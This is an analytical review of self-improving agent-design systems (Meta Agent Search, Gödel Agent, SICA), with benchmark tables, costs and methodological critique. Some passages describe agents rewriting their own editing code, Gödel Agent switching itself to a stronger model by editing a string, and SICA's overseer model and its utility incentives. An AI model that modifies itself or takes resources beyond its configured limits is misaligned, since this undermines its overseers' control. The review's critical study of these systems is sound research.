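Hu and colleagues also tested the top three mathematics agents, unchanged, on other benchmarks, where agents that had merely adapted to MGSM should do poorly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, the best of them solved 69.5%, while the best hand-made agent solved 43.6%. On GSM-Hard the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%.

These tests closely resemble the original one, MGSM, which consists of translated GSM8K problems. The lead shrank to 4 points on SVAMP and 3 on ASDiv, two other sets of word problems, but the hand-made agents already scored 79% and 89% on them, which left less room for improvement.

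The mathematics agents also reached an F1 score of up to 71.9 in reading, above every hand-made agent but well below the 79.4 of the agent the search found for reading. On GPQA they scored between 28.6% and 29.9%, slightly less than Self-Refine. So only part of what the search found in mathematics is useful for other kinds of tasks.

The names of these agents don't show how they work. Two of the three have "Multimodal" in their names, although they run on GPT-3.5, which handles only text. A related agent, whose code Hu and colleagues print, has the model write a "visual representation" of the problem in words, check it, and then use it to solve the problem.

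### Moving the agents to other models

The search developed its ARC agents with GPT-3.5, and Hu and colleagues also ran the best three on stronger models. Self-Refine is the most useful comparison because it was the strongest hand-made agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Share of ARC puzzles solved | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine (hand-made) | 6.7% | 6.3% | 23.0% | 39.3% |
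| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 38.7% |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3% | 8.3% | 32.3% | 39.7% |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7% | 9.7% | 37.0% | 48.3% |

On GPT-3.5, all three discovered agents solved about twice as many puzzles as Self-Refine. On Claude Sonnet, two of them scored about the same as Self-Refine, including the winner of the original search, which came last of the four. The third led Self-Refine by 9 points, but their margins of error (5.7 and 5.5 points) overlap.

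A forum post, *Linkpost Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, highlights the discovered agents' jump from 12–14% to 38–49% and predicts further gains with better models. The prediction is fair, but most of the improvement came from Claude Sonnet itself. Self-Refine rose by 33 points with the same change of model, a larger gain than two of the three discovered agents made.

The agent that kept its lead has a simpler feedback mechanism and more rounds of refinement. Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-3.5 is poor at judging and correcting its own answers and needs elaborate feedback, whereas stronger models do better with simpler feedback. If so, some of what a search finds is workarounds for one model's weaknesses, which a newer model may not need. The whole search would be worth rerunning with the stronger model, since a design found with GPT-3.5 isn't necessarily the best one for Claude Sonnet.

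### Does reading the archive help?

The stepping-stone account implies that the meta agent designs better agents because it has read the earlier ones. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this directly. They repeated the searches on DROP, MGSM, MMLU and GPQA with GPT-4o as designer, GPT-3.5 as executor, seven hand-made seeds and 30 iterations. They varied only the part of the archive that the meta agent could read. In their notation, each new agent is a draw from the meta agent's model Π:

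f_t ~ Π( · | φ(A) )

*A* is the archive, and φ selects what goes into the prompt. In the *cumulative* version, φ selects the whole archive, as in Meta Agent Search. In the *parallel* version, it selects only the seven seeds, so no new design can influence another. In the *evolutionary* version, it selects the seven highest-scoring agents so far.

El and colleagues ran each version three times per domain. After each run, they took the agent with the best score on the search set and tested it on held-out questions, 160 for GPQA and 200 for every other domain.

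| Held-out score | Best seed | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP, F1) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 38.4% | 41.2% | 51.8% | 53.5% |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 62.8% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.0% | 29.7% | 31.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

All three versions of the search beat the best seed on average. The parallel version, in which the meta agent ignored its earlier designs, did better in every domain than the cumulative version, in which it read all of them. However, about three-quarters of the parallel version's total lead comes from mathematics, where results varied by several points from run to run. With three runs per version, there is fairly good evidence that the full archive doesn't help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

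El and colleagues conclude that evolutionary selection improves performance. It beats the full archive on average, but has no clear advantage over the parallel version, in which the meta agent reads no new designs. The best agents from evolutionary selection averaged 60.3 on the search set, compared with 60.0 for the parallel version, but the parallel version's agents scored higher on held-out questions.

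In the parallel version of Meta Agent Search, the meta agent designs each agent independently of the earlier ones, yet the best-so-far curve still rises because each new agent is another chance at a higher score. If the cumulative version does no better than that, its rising curve is not evidence that the meta agent learns as it goes.

An earlier paper, *Weak-for-Strong* (2025), reported the same result for mathematics. On MGSM, the normal sequential search never exceeded the best of 30 agents the meta agent had designed independently at the start. James Zou is an author of both papers, so the two results are not fully independent.

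More recent work is consistent with them. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that the search's accuracy on GPQA often peaks early and then falls or levels off, and that its gains depend on lucky iterations. Every version of the search gains least on GPQA, so an early plateau there is not very surprising. In *RA-MoWE* (2026), a small version of the search used a weaker meta agent, either GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku. Self-Refine, a hand-made design, came first when all eight agents in the archive were re-scored on the full search set.

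A record of past attempts may fail to help because it makes the prompt long. *AdaptFlow* (2025) links the unsteady scores of such searches to accumulating context and a very large space of designs. El and colleagues report results that fit this explanation, though they did not vary the prompt's length separately. In mathematics, the 15 best agents of a cumulative run averaged 22.4% on the search set, against 39.8% in the parallel version, so the run with the full archive produced many weak agents as well as a weaker winner. The instruction to be "interestingly new" may also push the meta agent away from designs that work, an effect that would grow with the archive.

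El and colleagues did not test ARC, so the stepping stones that Hu and colleagues describe may have mattered there. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because GPT-4 may well have taken its critics from the archive and 25 independent attempts may still have produced something just as good. Hu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Ninety agents that solve the same questions

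A search that produces many agents could still be useful if they had different strengths, because a program could then send each question to the agent most likely to solve it. El and colleagues checked for this by comparing which questions each pair of agents got right. They used cosine similarity, which for right-or-wrong scores is the number of questions both agents solved divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each solved. Suppose two agents each solve 60 of 100 questions. If their successes were unrelated, they would both solve about 36 of the same questions, giving a similarity of 0.60. If they both solved 50 of the same questions, the similarity would be 0.83.

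El and colleagues found that the agents mostly solved the same questions. The evolutionary version generally produced the most similar agents, as one might expect when every new design descends from the same few parents. The cumulative version produced the least similar agents, but this may partly be because it produced more weak agents, which score as less alike on this measure. A second measure, the number of questions on which two agents differ, showed similar trends.

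They also counted the questions that at least one of the 90 agents from three runs had solved. This figure means little on the multiple-choice tests, since 90 agents guessing at random among four options would almost certainly answer every question correctly at least once. It is more informative in mathematics, where guessing rarely works. There, the 90 agents together solved between 89% and 95% of the search set, depending on the version, while the best single agents averaged at most 56.5%.

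GPT-3.5 could therefore produce the right answer to most of the questions that the best agent missed. It did so at least once, under some scaffold, in a very large number of calls. The search on MGSM seems to have stopped well short of what the frozen model could do. The difficulty was getting the right answer reliably and recognising it, whereas on GPQA the model may lack the knowledge.

### When the search repays its cost

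One search cost Hu and colleagues about $500 for ARC and $300 for each of the other domains, mostly for running the new agents on GPT-3.5. Discovered agents also tend to cost more per question than hand-made ones. El and colleagues asked how many questions an agent must answer to justify the cost of designing it.

Let *C*₀ be the cost of the search, *c* the cost per question and *a* the share of correct answers, with the subscripts *d* for the designed agent and *h* for the hand-made one. The designed agent is cheaper per correct answer once

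(C₀ + n × c_d) / (n × a_d) < c_h / a_h,

where *n* is the number of questions. Rearranged, this becomes

n > C₀ / (a_d × c_h / a_h − c_d),

provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it isn't, the designed agent costs more per correct answer even when the search is free, and no amount of use will repay it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a hand-made agent costs 1 cent per question and answers half of them correctly, so each correct answer costs 2 cents. A designed agent answers 60% correctly at 1.1 cents per question, or about 1.83 cents per correct answer. If the search that produced it cost $20, it breaks even after 20,000 questions. At 1.3 cents per question, each correct answer would cost about 2.17 cents, so the designed agent would never break even despite its higher accuracy.

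In El and colleagues' experiments, the designed agents repaid their cost only on DROP and MMLU, and only with the parallel version, after about 15,000 questions. The cumulative version, which matches Meta Agent Search, did not break even in any of the four domains. The parallel version did not break even in mathematics, because accuracy rose by 13 points but the cost of each answer rose by even more.

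Cost per correct answer is a sensible measure when a program can check the answers, because a buyer can discard the wrong ones and try again. When nobody can check them, a buyer may be willing to pay more for a higher share of correct answers, and El and colleagues acknowledge that other measures would suit such cases better. The calculation also depends on model prices. Hu and colleagues noted that GPT-4o-mini was better than GPT-3.5 at less than a third of the price. Using it would have made both the search and the hand-made agents cheaper.

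## Gödel Agent: editing the editing procedure at run time

Meta Agent Search relies on a fixed meta agent. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes that restriction. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but does not use its proofs. While running, it edits both the code that answers the questions and the code that does the editing.

### Two update rules

Yin and colleagues call the code that solves the task the *policy*, π. At step *t*, a score function *U* tests the policy in an environment *E*, such as a set of mathematics questions with known answers, and returns the feedback r_t = U(E, π_t). With a fixed meta agent, the update is

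π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t)

The improver *I* has no subscript because it never changes. A second meta agent that edited the first would only move the restriction up a level, as *Hyperagents* (2026) points out. Gödel Agent instead lets the improver edit itself:

(π_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)

The current improver receives its own code and a goal *g*, written in words, and returns new versions of itself and the policy. For example, an improver 5 that never reads the error messages from failed questions can write an improver 6 that does. Improver 6 then makes the next edit to the policy.

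Gödel Agent gets feedback only on the policy, whereas the Self-Taught Optimizer scored its improvers directly. A better improver raises Gödel Agent's score only if it later writes better policies.

### Patching a running program

Gödel Agent is written in Python, which lets a program replace its own functions in memory while it runs. Programmers call this *monkey patching*. If the agent writes a new function and assigns it to the name `solver`, every later call to `solver` runs the new code.

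The main function is harder to replace because it is running when the edit happens. Python finishes a call with the code it started with, so an ordinary loop would keep repeating the old instructions. Yin and colleagues therefore made the main function recursive. Each round ends with the function calling itself, and the new call uses whatever version is in memory by then.

In each round, the language model sees the agent's code, the latest feedback and the goal, and chooses a sequence of actions. There are four basic ones:

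- `self_inspect` reads the agent's current code from memory.
- `interact` tests the current policy and returns its score.
- `self_update` replaces code in the policy or the improver.
- `continue_improve` calls the main function again.

Yin and colleagues added four aids: a step for writing out an analysis before acting, error handling that passes the error message to the next round, a tool for running code, and a tool for calling a language model.

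The published algorithm has no acceptance test. `self_update` installs the new code regardless of its score, and the agent itself has to detect any drop in score and undo the change.

Gödel Agent was intended to free the search from human design choices, but its goal prompt still contains some. The prompt suggests techniques "like: LLM Debate, Step-back Abstraction, Dynamic Assignment of Roles", which closely match three of the hand-made designs that Gödel Agent was meant to beat. It also instructs the agent not to change the interface of any function.

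### Scores beside Meta Agent Search

For each task, Yin and colleagues ran six independent cycles of at most 30 iterations each, starting from a chain-of-thought policy. GPT-4o did the editing and GPT-3.5 answered the test questions. The four benchmarks and question set sizes match those of Hu and colleagues.

| Held-out score | Chain of thought | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
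|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP, F1) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 28.0% | 53.4% | 64.2% | 90.6% |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 65.4% | 69.6% | 70.9% | 87.9% |
| Science (GPQA) | 29.2% | 34.6% | 34.9% | 55.7% |

The restricted version is the fair comparison. It has a large lead only in mathematics. Its leads on MMLU and GPQA are 1.3 and 0.3 points, well inside margins of error of about 3 points, and its lead in reading is small.

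Even that lead depends on which run of Meta Agent Search is used for comparison. The run that started with an empty archive reached 67.5%, slightly more than Gödel Agent. Yin and colleagues also don't explain how they turned six cycles into one reported score, and their margins of error account only for the choice of test questions, not for differences between cycles. The table is therefore weak evidence that an editable improver beats a fixed one.

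The winning mathematics policy prompts GPT-3.5 for five answers in the role of a "math problem solver", with an instruction to verify each step, and returns the most common answer. This is self-consistency with one extra instruction, yet hand-made self-consistency is listed at 28.2%. The extra instruction seems unlikely to account for the 36-point difference.

More likely, the two programs differ in smaller ways, such as how they request and read the answer, because Yin and colleagues copied the baseline scores from Hu and colleagues instead of rerunning the baselines. In an analysis it wrote during one mathematics run, the agent reported that a solver with a single model call scored 45% on the search set. If that solver also used GPT-3.5, much of the climb from 28% to 64% may be unrelated to the design.

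Yin and colleagues describe the science policy as highly diverse, but the printed code uses one role, "science professor", and requests five answers at temperature zero. At that setting the five answers will be nearly identical, so the vote among them changes little.

Yin and colleagues also plotted a mathematics run against 30 random samples generated with the starting policy's prompts. The samples stayed near 30%, while Gödel Agent's curve rose with occasional dips. This seems to show only that repeating the starting policy doesn't improve results. A harder test would have GPT-4o write 30 policies independently and keep the best, as in El and colleagues' parallel version of Meta Agent Search. That version reached 51.8% in mathematics.

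Gödel Agent looks cheaper. Yin and colleagues put a full run of 30 iterations at about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. Six such runs would cost about $90, still less than the $300.

### When the agent calls GPT-4o

The unrestricted version scores far higher on all four benchmarks. Yin and colleagues found that this was mainly because the agent called stronger models, such as GPT-4o, on some tasks. In the policies printed in the paper, the model's name is an argument in the code, so the agent can replace "gpt-3.5-turbo" by editing one string.

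That edit is sensible for a user who only wants correct answers, but it means the last column can't measure what scaffold edits add to a frozen model, because the model changed partway through. The necessary control is GPT-4o with plain chain of thought, which the paper doesn't report. If GPT-4o alone scored near 90% in mathematics, the agent's other edits added almost nothing there.

Thirty iterations of editing the code around GPT-3.5 raised the score on GPQA, the science benchmark, by about 6 points, and access to stronger models raised it by another 21. This fits Hu and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer these questions.

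### One hundred runs in mathematics

Yin and colleagues ran 100 optimisation trials on MGSM to check how reliable the process is. Accuracy dropped temporarily in 92% of the trials and ended below the starting policy's in 14%, and 4% of the trials terminated unexpectedly.

The 92% is weak evidence that the edits did harm. Chance alone can move a score on a search set of 128 questions by about 4 points, so a run of up to 30 iterations would probably include a drop even if every edit were harmless. Yin and colleagues don't report how large the drops were.

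The 14% is more serious, because a rule that always restored the best version so far would have kept every run from ending below its starting score on the questions used for the search. Yin and colleagues (2025) write on their project page that the agent rolls back regressions. In the 2024 paper, though, the agent decides whether to roll back, and the goal prompt mentions restoring an earlier state only for persistent bugs.

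Unexpected terminations typically happened when the agent damaged its own improver, leaving nothing that could repair it. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) rates Gödel Agent as only partly meeting each of the paper's four criteria for recursive self-design, noting that the agent has no archive.

Yin and colleagues also removed the four aids one at a time. The mathematics score fell from 64.2% to 49.4% without error handling, 50.8% without the analysis step, 57.1% without the code-running tool, and 60.4% without the model-calling tool. The agent can write its own replacements for these two tools, which may be why removing them lowered the score less.

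*Gödel Agent* did not test a version that could edit only its policy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from editing the improver, the feature that sets this system apart. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes such a comparison for another system. Over five rounds, average scores rose by 26.2 points when the improver was updated and by 20.7 when it stayed fixed. Both curves flattened, with fifth-round gains of 1.4 and 0.7 points. This suggests that a better improver can delay a plateau without preventing it. However, that loop works on data as well as the scaffold, so it isn't a clean test of edits around a frozen model.

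### Six failures, then a search program

In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can be combined as (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Gödel Agent's starting policy was to describe the game to a language model and ask for a solution.

In one run, after six failed attempts to improve this policy, the agent discarded it and wrote a search program that never calls a language model. The program picks two numbers, applies an operation, puts the result back with the remaining numbers, and repeats until one number is left. Four numbers allow at most 9,216 such sequences, which a computer can check almost instantly. Yin and colleagues report that the program reached 100% accuracy.

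The original prompt requires a single expression that equals 24, but the program as printed returns a list of steps followed by the total. The 100% score therefore depends on a scoring rule that the paper doesn't describe. The method is sound, because an exhaustive search will find a solution whenever one exists.

This is arguably an improvement of the agent. The program works on instances the agent has never seen, so it isn't a set of memorised answers. The goal prompt recommends nothing more specific than "creative algorithms" when simple methods fall short, and an agent that could only reword prompts could not have made the switch.

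The case against calling this a better agent seems stronger. The new policy plays Game of 24 well but can do nothing else, and writing it did not make the improver better at its next edit. The policy uses no language model at test time, so its score can't show how much a scaffold improves a model's performance. The agent found this solver after six other attempts, but a programmer who asked GPT-4o for one would probably have received much the same code at the first request. Comparing the edited improver with the original on a new task could show whether the agent had improved, but Yin and colleagues report no such comparison.

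The same change can also fail badly. At iteration 6 of one mathematics run, the agent replaced the model with a program that looks for words such as "total" or "less" and then adds or subtracts the numbers in the question. If it finds no keyword, it answers 0. MGSM consists of multi-step problems in several languages, so this program can't have solved many of them. By iteration 14 the agent was calling GPT-3.5 again. A comment in the code from iteration 20 contains the meaningless phrase "rabbit-proof syntax tactline".

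### Strong and weak starting policies

In other Game of 24 runs, the agent kept the language model and improved the code around it. In one run, having code check the proposed answers added more than 10 points, and trying again with additional data added more than 15. The agent also edited its improver, adding more detailed error traces and parallel optimisation, but Yin and colleagues don't measure how much those edits contributed. They report an overall rise from 4% to 78% on their project page.

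Gödel Agent tests how much the starting policy matters by beginning runs from four policies: Tree of Thoughts, chain of thought, a basic prompt, and a prompt that deliberately produced answers in the wrong format. Runs that began with weaker policies gained more and took longer to level off than those that began with stronger ones, but they never passed the results with Tree of Thoughts.

This is partly because a policy that starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points, and a broken answer format is easy to fix. Yin and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the limits of current models, which they think are unlikely to invent anything better than the best published methods. But in another run, the agent reached 100% on the same game by writing a program that used a textbook search algorithm. The runs with weak starts therefore levelled off well below what the model could achieve, because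 of the path they happened to take.

### Later tests with smaller models

Yin and colleagues presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in Vienna in July 2025. Its scores date from the GPT-3.5 period. Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with current frontier models, though two groups have tried the method with small models.

Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026) report in *POLARIS* that they could not get Gödel Agent to work with the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on two 32-gigabyte graphics cards. After each test of the policy, Gödel Agent stores 20 sample questions with the model's answers and feedback, and it keeps the last ten steps of its history. The prompt therefore grew, and every run that kept the last five tool messages ran out of memory. With only three, fewer runs crashed, but the agent repeated itself and made up tool calls. Their modified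 version, also called POLARIS, reflects on three or five failures at a time and makes small patches. They report gains on all four of their benchmarks.

In *From Frontier to Frugal*, Akbar, Qu and colleagues had more memory, 192 gigabytes across eight graphics cards. They ran the original code with Qwen3-4B as both editor and solver. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 76.6% on the mathematics test MGSM and from 77.1% to 79.7% on MMLU. If they used the original 800 test questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the MGSM gain could easily be luck. Many of the edits improved how the program extracted answers from the model's text and handled errors.

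The small model also tended to stop early when its scores looked satisfactory. Akbar and colleagues had to add an instruction that it "MUST continue evolving in EVERY cycle", so it did not keep the loop running on its own. Its starting score also shows how dated the 2024 results are. Before any self-editing, this model, with 4 billion weights, scored 11 points higher in mathematics than GPT-3.5 did with Gödel Agent's best policy.

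More generally, according to a summary of *Meta^n*, self-editing systems must leave part of their editing machinery alone to stay stable, which limits them in practice to about two levels of self-improvement. *Meta^n* keeps its editing operation fixed and applies it repeatedly to its own output. Gödel Agent crashed in four of 100 runs, which illustrates the danger of self-editing, but the other 96 survived even though the agent could edit its whole improver. Yin and colleagues also worry that an agent could gradually make its code too complicated for it to understand and improve, but their runs of at most 30 iterations were too short to test this.

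## SICA: a coding agent that edits its own repository

Gödel Agent could edit its own editing code, but its test tasks were mostly questions in mathematics, reading and science. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied self-editing to programming, where the test tasks resemble the work of improving the agent. Their agent, SICA, reads and edits files, runs shell commands, and can work on any repository, including its own. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 17% to 53% within 15 iterations.

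Robeyns and colleagues presented SICA at a 2025 workshop on self-improving models and believe it is the first general-purpose coding agent to improve itself. The Self-Taught Optimizer handled only small algorithmic puzzles, and Gödel Agent changes small parts of itself through special-purpose tools.

### The best agent so far makes the next edit

In each iteration, a script tests the newest agent on every benchmark and stores the agent's code and results in an archive. The script then picks the best agent in the archive and runs it on its own code, with instructions to look through the archive, identify an improvement and implement it. The edited code becomes the next agent. Meta Agent Search has a similar loop, but its fixed meta agent writes a single function, whereas SICA can change its whole codebase.

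SICA adds every new agent to its archive, but only the agent with the best result so far makes the next edit. An edit that ruins the agent therefore wastes one iteration, whereas Gödel Agent might never recover from such an edit.

The base agent can open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and do simple calculations. A main agent splits up each task and passes the parts to three sub-agents, for coding, problem solving and reasoning. While they work, a language model called the "overseer" checks for loops and distractions, and can send the agent a message or stop it. Most of these components call Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the second version), but the reasoning sub-agent calls OpenAI's o3-mini. The weights of both models stay fixed throughout.

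Robeyns and colleagues call this starting point sophisticated, but the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, describes it as a minimal agent that "can just about perform the meta-improvement task". The agent has elaborate oversight but no efficient way to edit files or navigate code. To change one line, it must rewrite the whole file. Any experienced programmer would fix that early, so the run began with some large and fairly obvious improvements available.

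### A ten-minute editing session

Robeyns and colleagues print the log of one session. A sub-agent first compares earlier agents in the archive and looks at the problems on which they did best and worst. This gives SICA much better evidence about why an agent fails than Meta Agent Search, which gave its meta agent only scores. The sub-agent then consults the reasoning model and recommends a new tool that summarises changes to files. A coding sub-agent writes the tool and some tests, repairs an error, and records the change in a log.

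Another coding sub-agent then checks the work. It tries to run the complete new agent, but the command fails after two minutes, so it tests the new tool separately and reports success. This doesn't establish that the whole agent still works, so the benchmarks have to test that.

The log also contains a small example of recursion. The agent makes several changes to its own code with `diff_patch_edit`, a tool that replaces selected lines. An earlier edit appears to have added this tool, since the base agent could only overwrite files. Robeyns and colleagues don't measure whether such tools make later edits better or only quicker. A swap test, in which the base agent and a later agent each edit the same code, could have shown which.

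### Cost and speed count for half the utility

A utility score decides which agent is best. For each problem, it combines the benchmark score (from 0 to 1), the cost in dollars and the time in seconds:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / 10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300))

The script stops any attempt after 300 seconds and halves its utility.

Agent 14, which reached 53% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged 62% across the four coding benchmarks in the run, at $2.20 and 117 seconds per problem. Its utility was roughly

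0.5 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.61 ≈ 0.66.

Agent 12 solved only 44% of the SWE-bench tasks and averaged 59% overall, but it needed just $1.58 and 104 seconds. Its utility comes to about 0.67. By this estimate, the agent with the headline score was not the best agent in the archive. (The estimate gives the four benchmarks equal weight and leaves out the timeout penalty, which can't be recovered from published averages.)

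Under the same assumptions, one percentage point on SWE-bench adds as much utility as saving 5 cents or 1.5 seconds per problem. An agent that gave up immediately on every task would have a utility close to 0.5, because it would spend almost no money or time. The base agent's utility was only about 0.59.

The timeout rule can give a failed attempt a higher utility than a successful one. An agent that solves a task but hits the time limit after spending $1 gets (0.5 + 0.225 + 0) / 2, or about 0.36. An agent that fails the same task after 30 seconds, having spent 20 cents, gets 0.47. There is no sign that SICA learned to give up early, but the SWE-bench curve measures only part of what the search rewarded.

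### Sixteen agents on SWE-bench Verified

The table gives the score of each agent on the 50 SWE-bench tasks, along with the edit that produced it and its estimated utility.

| Iteration | Edit | SWE-bench Verified | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (base agent) | 17% | 0.59 |
| 1 | Editor that chooses an editing method | 14% | 0.60 |
| 2 | Faster tool for overwriting files | 17% | 0.56 |
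| 3 | Editing by changed lines added to the editor | 22% | 0.60 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the editing code | 38% | 0.57 |
| 5 | Code summaries based on text search | 30% | 0.59 |
| 6 | Clean-up of the editor's inputs | 37% | 0.62 |
| 7 | Tracking of file states to verify edits | 33% | 0.61 |
| 8 | Shorter reports of changes | 27% | 0.61 |
| 9 | Symbol locator that parses the code | 47% | 0.64 |
| 10 | Routing of file-editing tasks | 46% | 0.67 |
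| 11 | Special handling of files over 100 KB | 44% | 0.64 |
| 12 | Symbol locator that adds text search | 44% | 0.67 |
| 13 | Less surrounding code in change reports | 27% | 0.63 |
| 14 | Faster parsing in the symbol locator | 53% | 0.66 |
| 15 | not listed | 51% | 0.68 |

A score of 17% on 50 tasks would mean 8.5 tasks solved, so scores like this can't come from grading each task once as right or wrong. Half credit for solutions that ran out of time might explain them.

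The total rise is too large to be luck. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of 5 to 7 points, and the gap between the base agent and agent 14 is 36 points. But most of the individual ups and downs could be chance, so it helps to average neighbouring agents. The curve then looks more like three steps than a steady climb, with averages of 18% for agents 0 to 3, 33% for agents 4 to 8, and 45% for agents 9 to 15.

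The 53% is the highest of seven scores on the last step, so it probably overstates what agent 14 can do. All of these scores also come from the search set. The agent could look up the problems it had failed, so it could have tailored its tools to those 50 tasks. None of the listed edits looks specific to one task, but Robeyns and colleagues don't report a score on held-out SWE-bench tasks, which could show whether this tailoring happened.

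### Which edits caused the jumps

The first large jump, from 22% to 38%, came at iteration 4, when the agent simplified some tests of its own editing code. That edit was meant to make the code easier to maintain and seems unlikely to have helped the agent fix bugs in other projects. A more likely cause is the line-based editing added in iteration 3. Chance may have lowered agent 3's score and somewhat raised agent 4's.

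Better editing could raise the score in two ways. An agent that changes only the relevant lines is less likely to damage the rest of a file. It also writes far fewer tokens, which leaves more of the 300 seconds for finding the bug, so the gain in score might have been smaller with a longer time limit.

The jump to 47% at iteration 9 is easier to explain, because the agent gained a tool that parses Python code into a syntax tree (a structured outline of its functions, classes and variables) and uses it to find where the code defines a name. The score on a separate test of locating such definitions rose from 33% to 40% in the same iteration, and the next three agents stayed near 45% on SWE-bench. Robeyns and colleagues credit the tool with gains on other tasks too. But it wouldn't help with a project in Go, and they note that the gains may depend on the benchmarks being mostly in Python.

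The curve is flat between iterations 9 and 12, then drops to 27% at iteration 13. To save tokens, that iteration's edit left less surrounding code in the agent's reports of its changes. The model may have needed that code to notice its mistakes. But the 17-point drop is just under two standard errors, so chance could also explain much of it.

Agent 14 scored 53%, 9 points more than agent 12. Agent 12 is its ancestor, since the edit at iteration 14 changes the symbol locator introduced at iteration 12. The gain over agent 13 is larger, at 26 points, but agent 13 would not have been the parent because it was not the best agent in the archive. Even the 9-point gain is hard to credit to the edit, which was supposed to improve the locator, because the score for locating definitions fell from 38% for agent 12 to 34% for agent 14.

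All of these explanations rest mainly on timing. Robeyns and colleagues did not remove the tools one at a time, which would have shown how much each edit contributed, or retest the same agent, which would have shown how much scores vary without any edit.

### The other coding tasks

The search set also included 50 competition-style programming questions from LiveCodeBench and two tests that Robeyns and colleagues built from public repositories. One requires the agent to edit a file to match a later version, and the other is the test of locating definitions.

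| Benchmark | Base agent | Agent 15 | Range over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| File editing | 82% | 91% | 82–96% |
| Locating definitions | 35% | 40% | 31–43% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65% | 71% | 54–71% |

The gain on LiveCodeBench is three questions out of 50, which could easily be luck. The lowest LiveCodeBench score, 54%, came from agent 4, which also made the first jump on SWE-bench. Competition problems are short and self-contained, so better tools for finding and editing code help little with them. The scores for locating definitions are low partly because some of the definitions were in external libraries that Robeyns and colleagues hadn't installed.

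The agents also became slightly cheaper and faster. From the base agent to agent 15, the average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70 and the average time from 130 to 115 seconds, although the number of tokens rose from 240,000 to 300,000. More of the tokens came from a cache of text that the model provider had already processed, and the provider charges less for these.

### Little to gain on reasoning tasks

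In a separate experiment, Robeyns and colleagues ran the loop on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA science questions. The agent added a geometry specialist, an independent verifier for mathematics, a symbolic calculator and other aids, but its scores barely improved.

Robeyns and colleagues attribute this to the model already being strong. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond without any scaffold. In many attempts, SICA's main agent handed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent and used little else. The researchers also suspect that some added components hurt performance. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in one long chain of thought, and a scaffold that imposes its own steps may interrupt it.

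The model's strength can't fully explain why the curve flattened, because the complete agent averaged only 76% on the two tests, while o3-mini alone averages 83%. The agent should have gained about 7 points by passing every question to o3-mini at the high reasoning setting and returning the answer unchanged, an edit that would mostly have meant deleting code. The curve therefore flattened below what the frozen models could already do, perhaps because the agent is prompted for an improvement at each iteration and tends to respond by adding a component. If the sub-agent ran at a lower reasoning setting, that could also explain some of the gap.

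Robeyns and colleagues conclude more broadly from this experiment that changing the scaffold without changing the weights seems to have limits. They find this somewhat reassuring, since they expect that a system that also updated its weights would be riskier. They hope future work will train models together with the scaffold, so that each makes better use of the other.

### The cost of always following the best agent

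SICA builds only on the agent that is currently best. Agent 4 was the first to do well on SWE-bench, but it was slow and expensive, and its estimated utility was lower than the base agent's, so it probably never became a parent. If so, and if its score wasn't luck, later agents had to rediscover whatever made it better at fixing bugs. By the same estimates, agent 14 was about seven edits away from the base agent, so roughly half of the edits before it produced agents that SICA never built on.

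Early choices can also steer the rest of a run. The agent's first edit was a new file editor, and 10 of the 14 listed edits deal with editing files or reporting changes to them. The other four help the agent find or summarise code. No listed edit makes it try several fixes and choose among them, or reproduce a bug before repairing it, though either could plausibly help on SWE-bench. The benchmarks could also explain this narrow focus, because two of the four directly tested file editing and code navigation. It would take several runs to tell whether the first edit or the choice of benchmarks mattered more.

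Robeyns and colleagues report only one run for each experiment. The README on Ecosyste.ms lists reducing the variance between runs as future work, with the comment that early features often influence later ones. The researchers evidently regarded the variance as a problem, but the paper gives no figure for it, and another run of 15 iterations might have ended well below or well above 53%. Later researchers have reported more on this style of search by testing an ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine that imitates it and by rerunning SICA as a baseline.

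Repeating the experiment would have been expensive. Robeyns and colleagues report an average cost of about $2 for each attempt at a problem. With 16 agents and at least 100 problems per agent, testing alone would cost more than $3,000, while the editing session described above cost about $6. Retesting a few agents, such as 0, 4, 9 and 14, on fresh tasks would have been a cheaper way to learn more from the same run.

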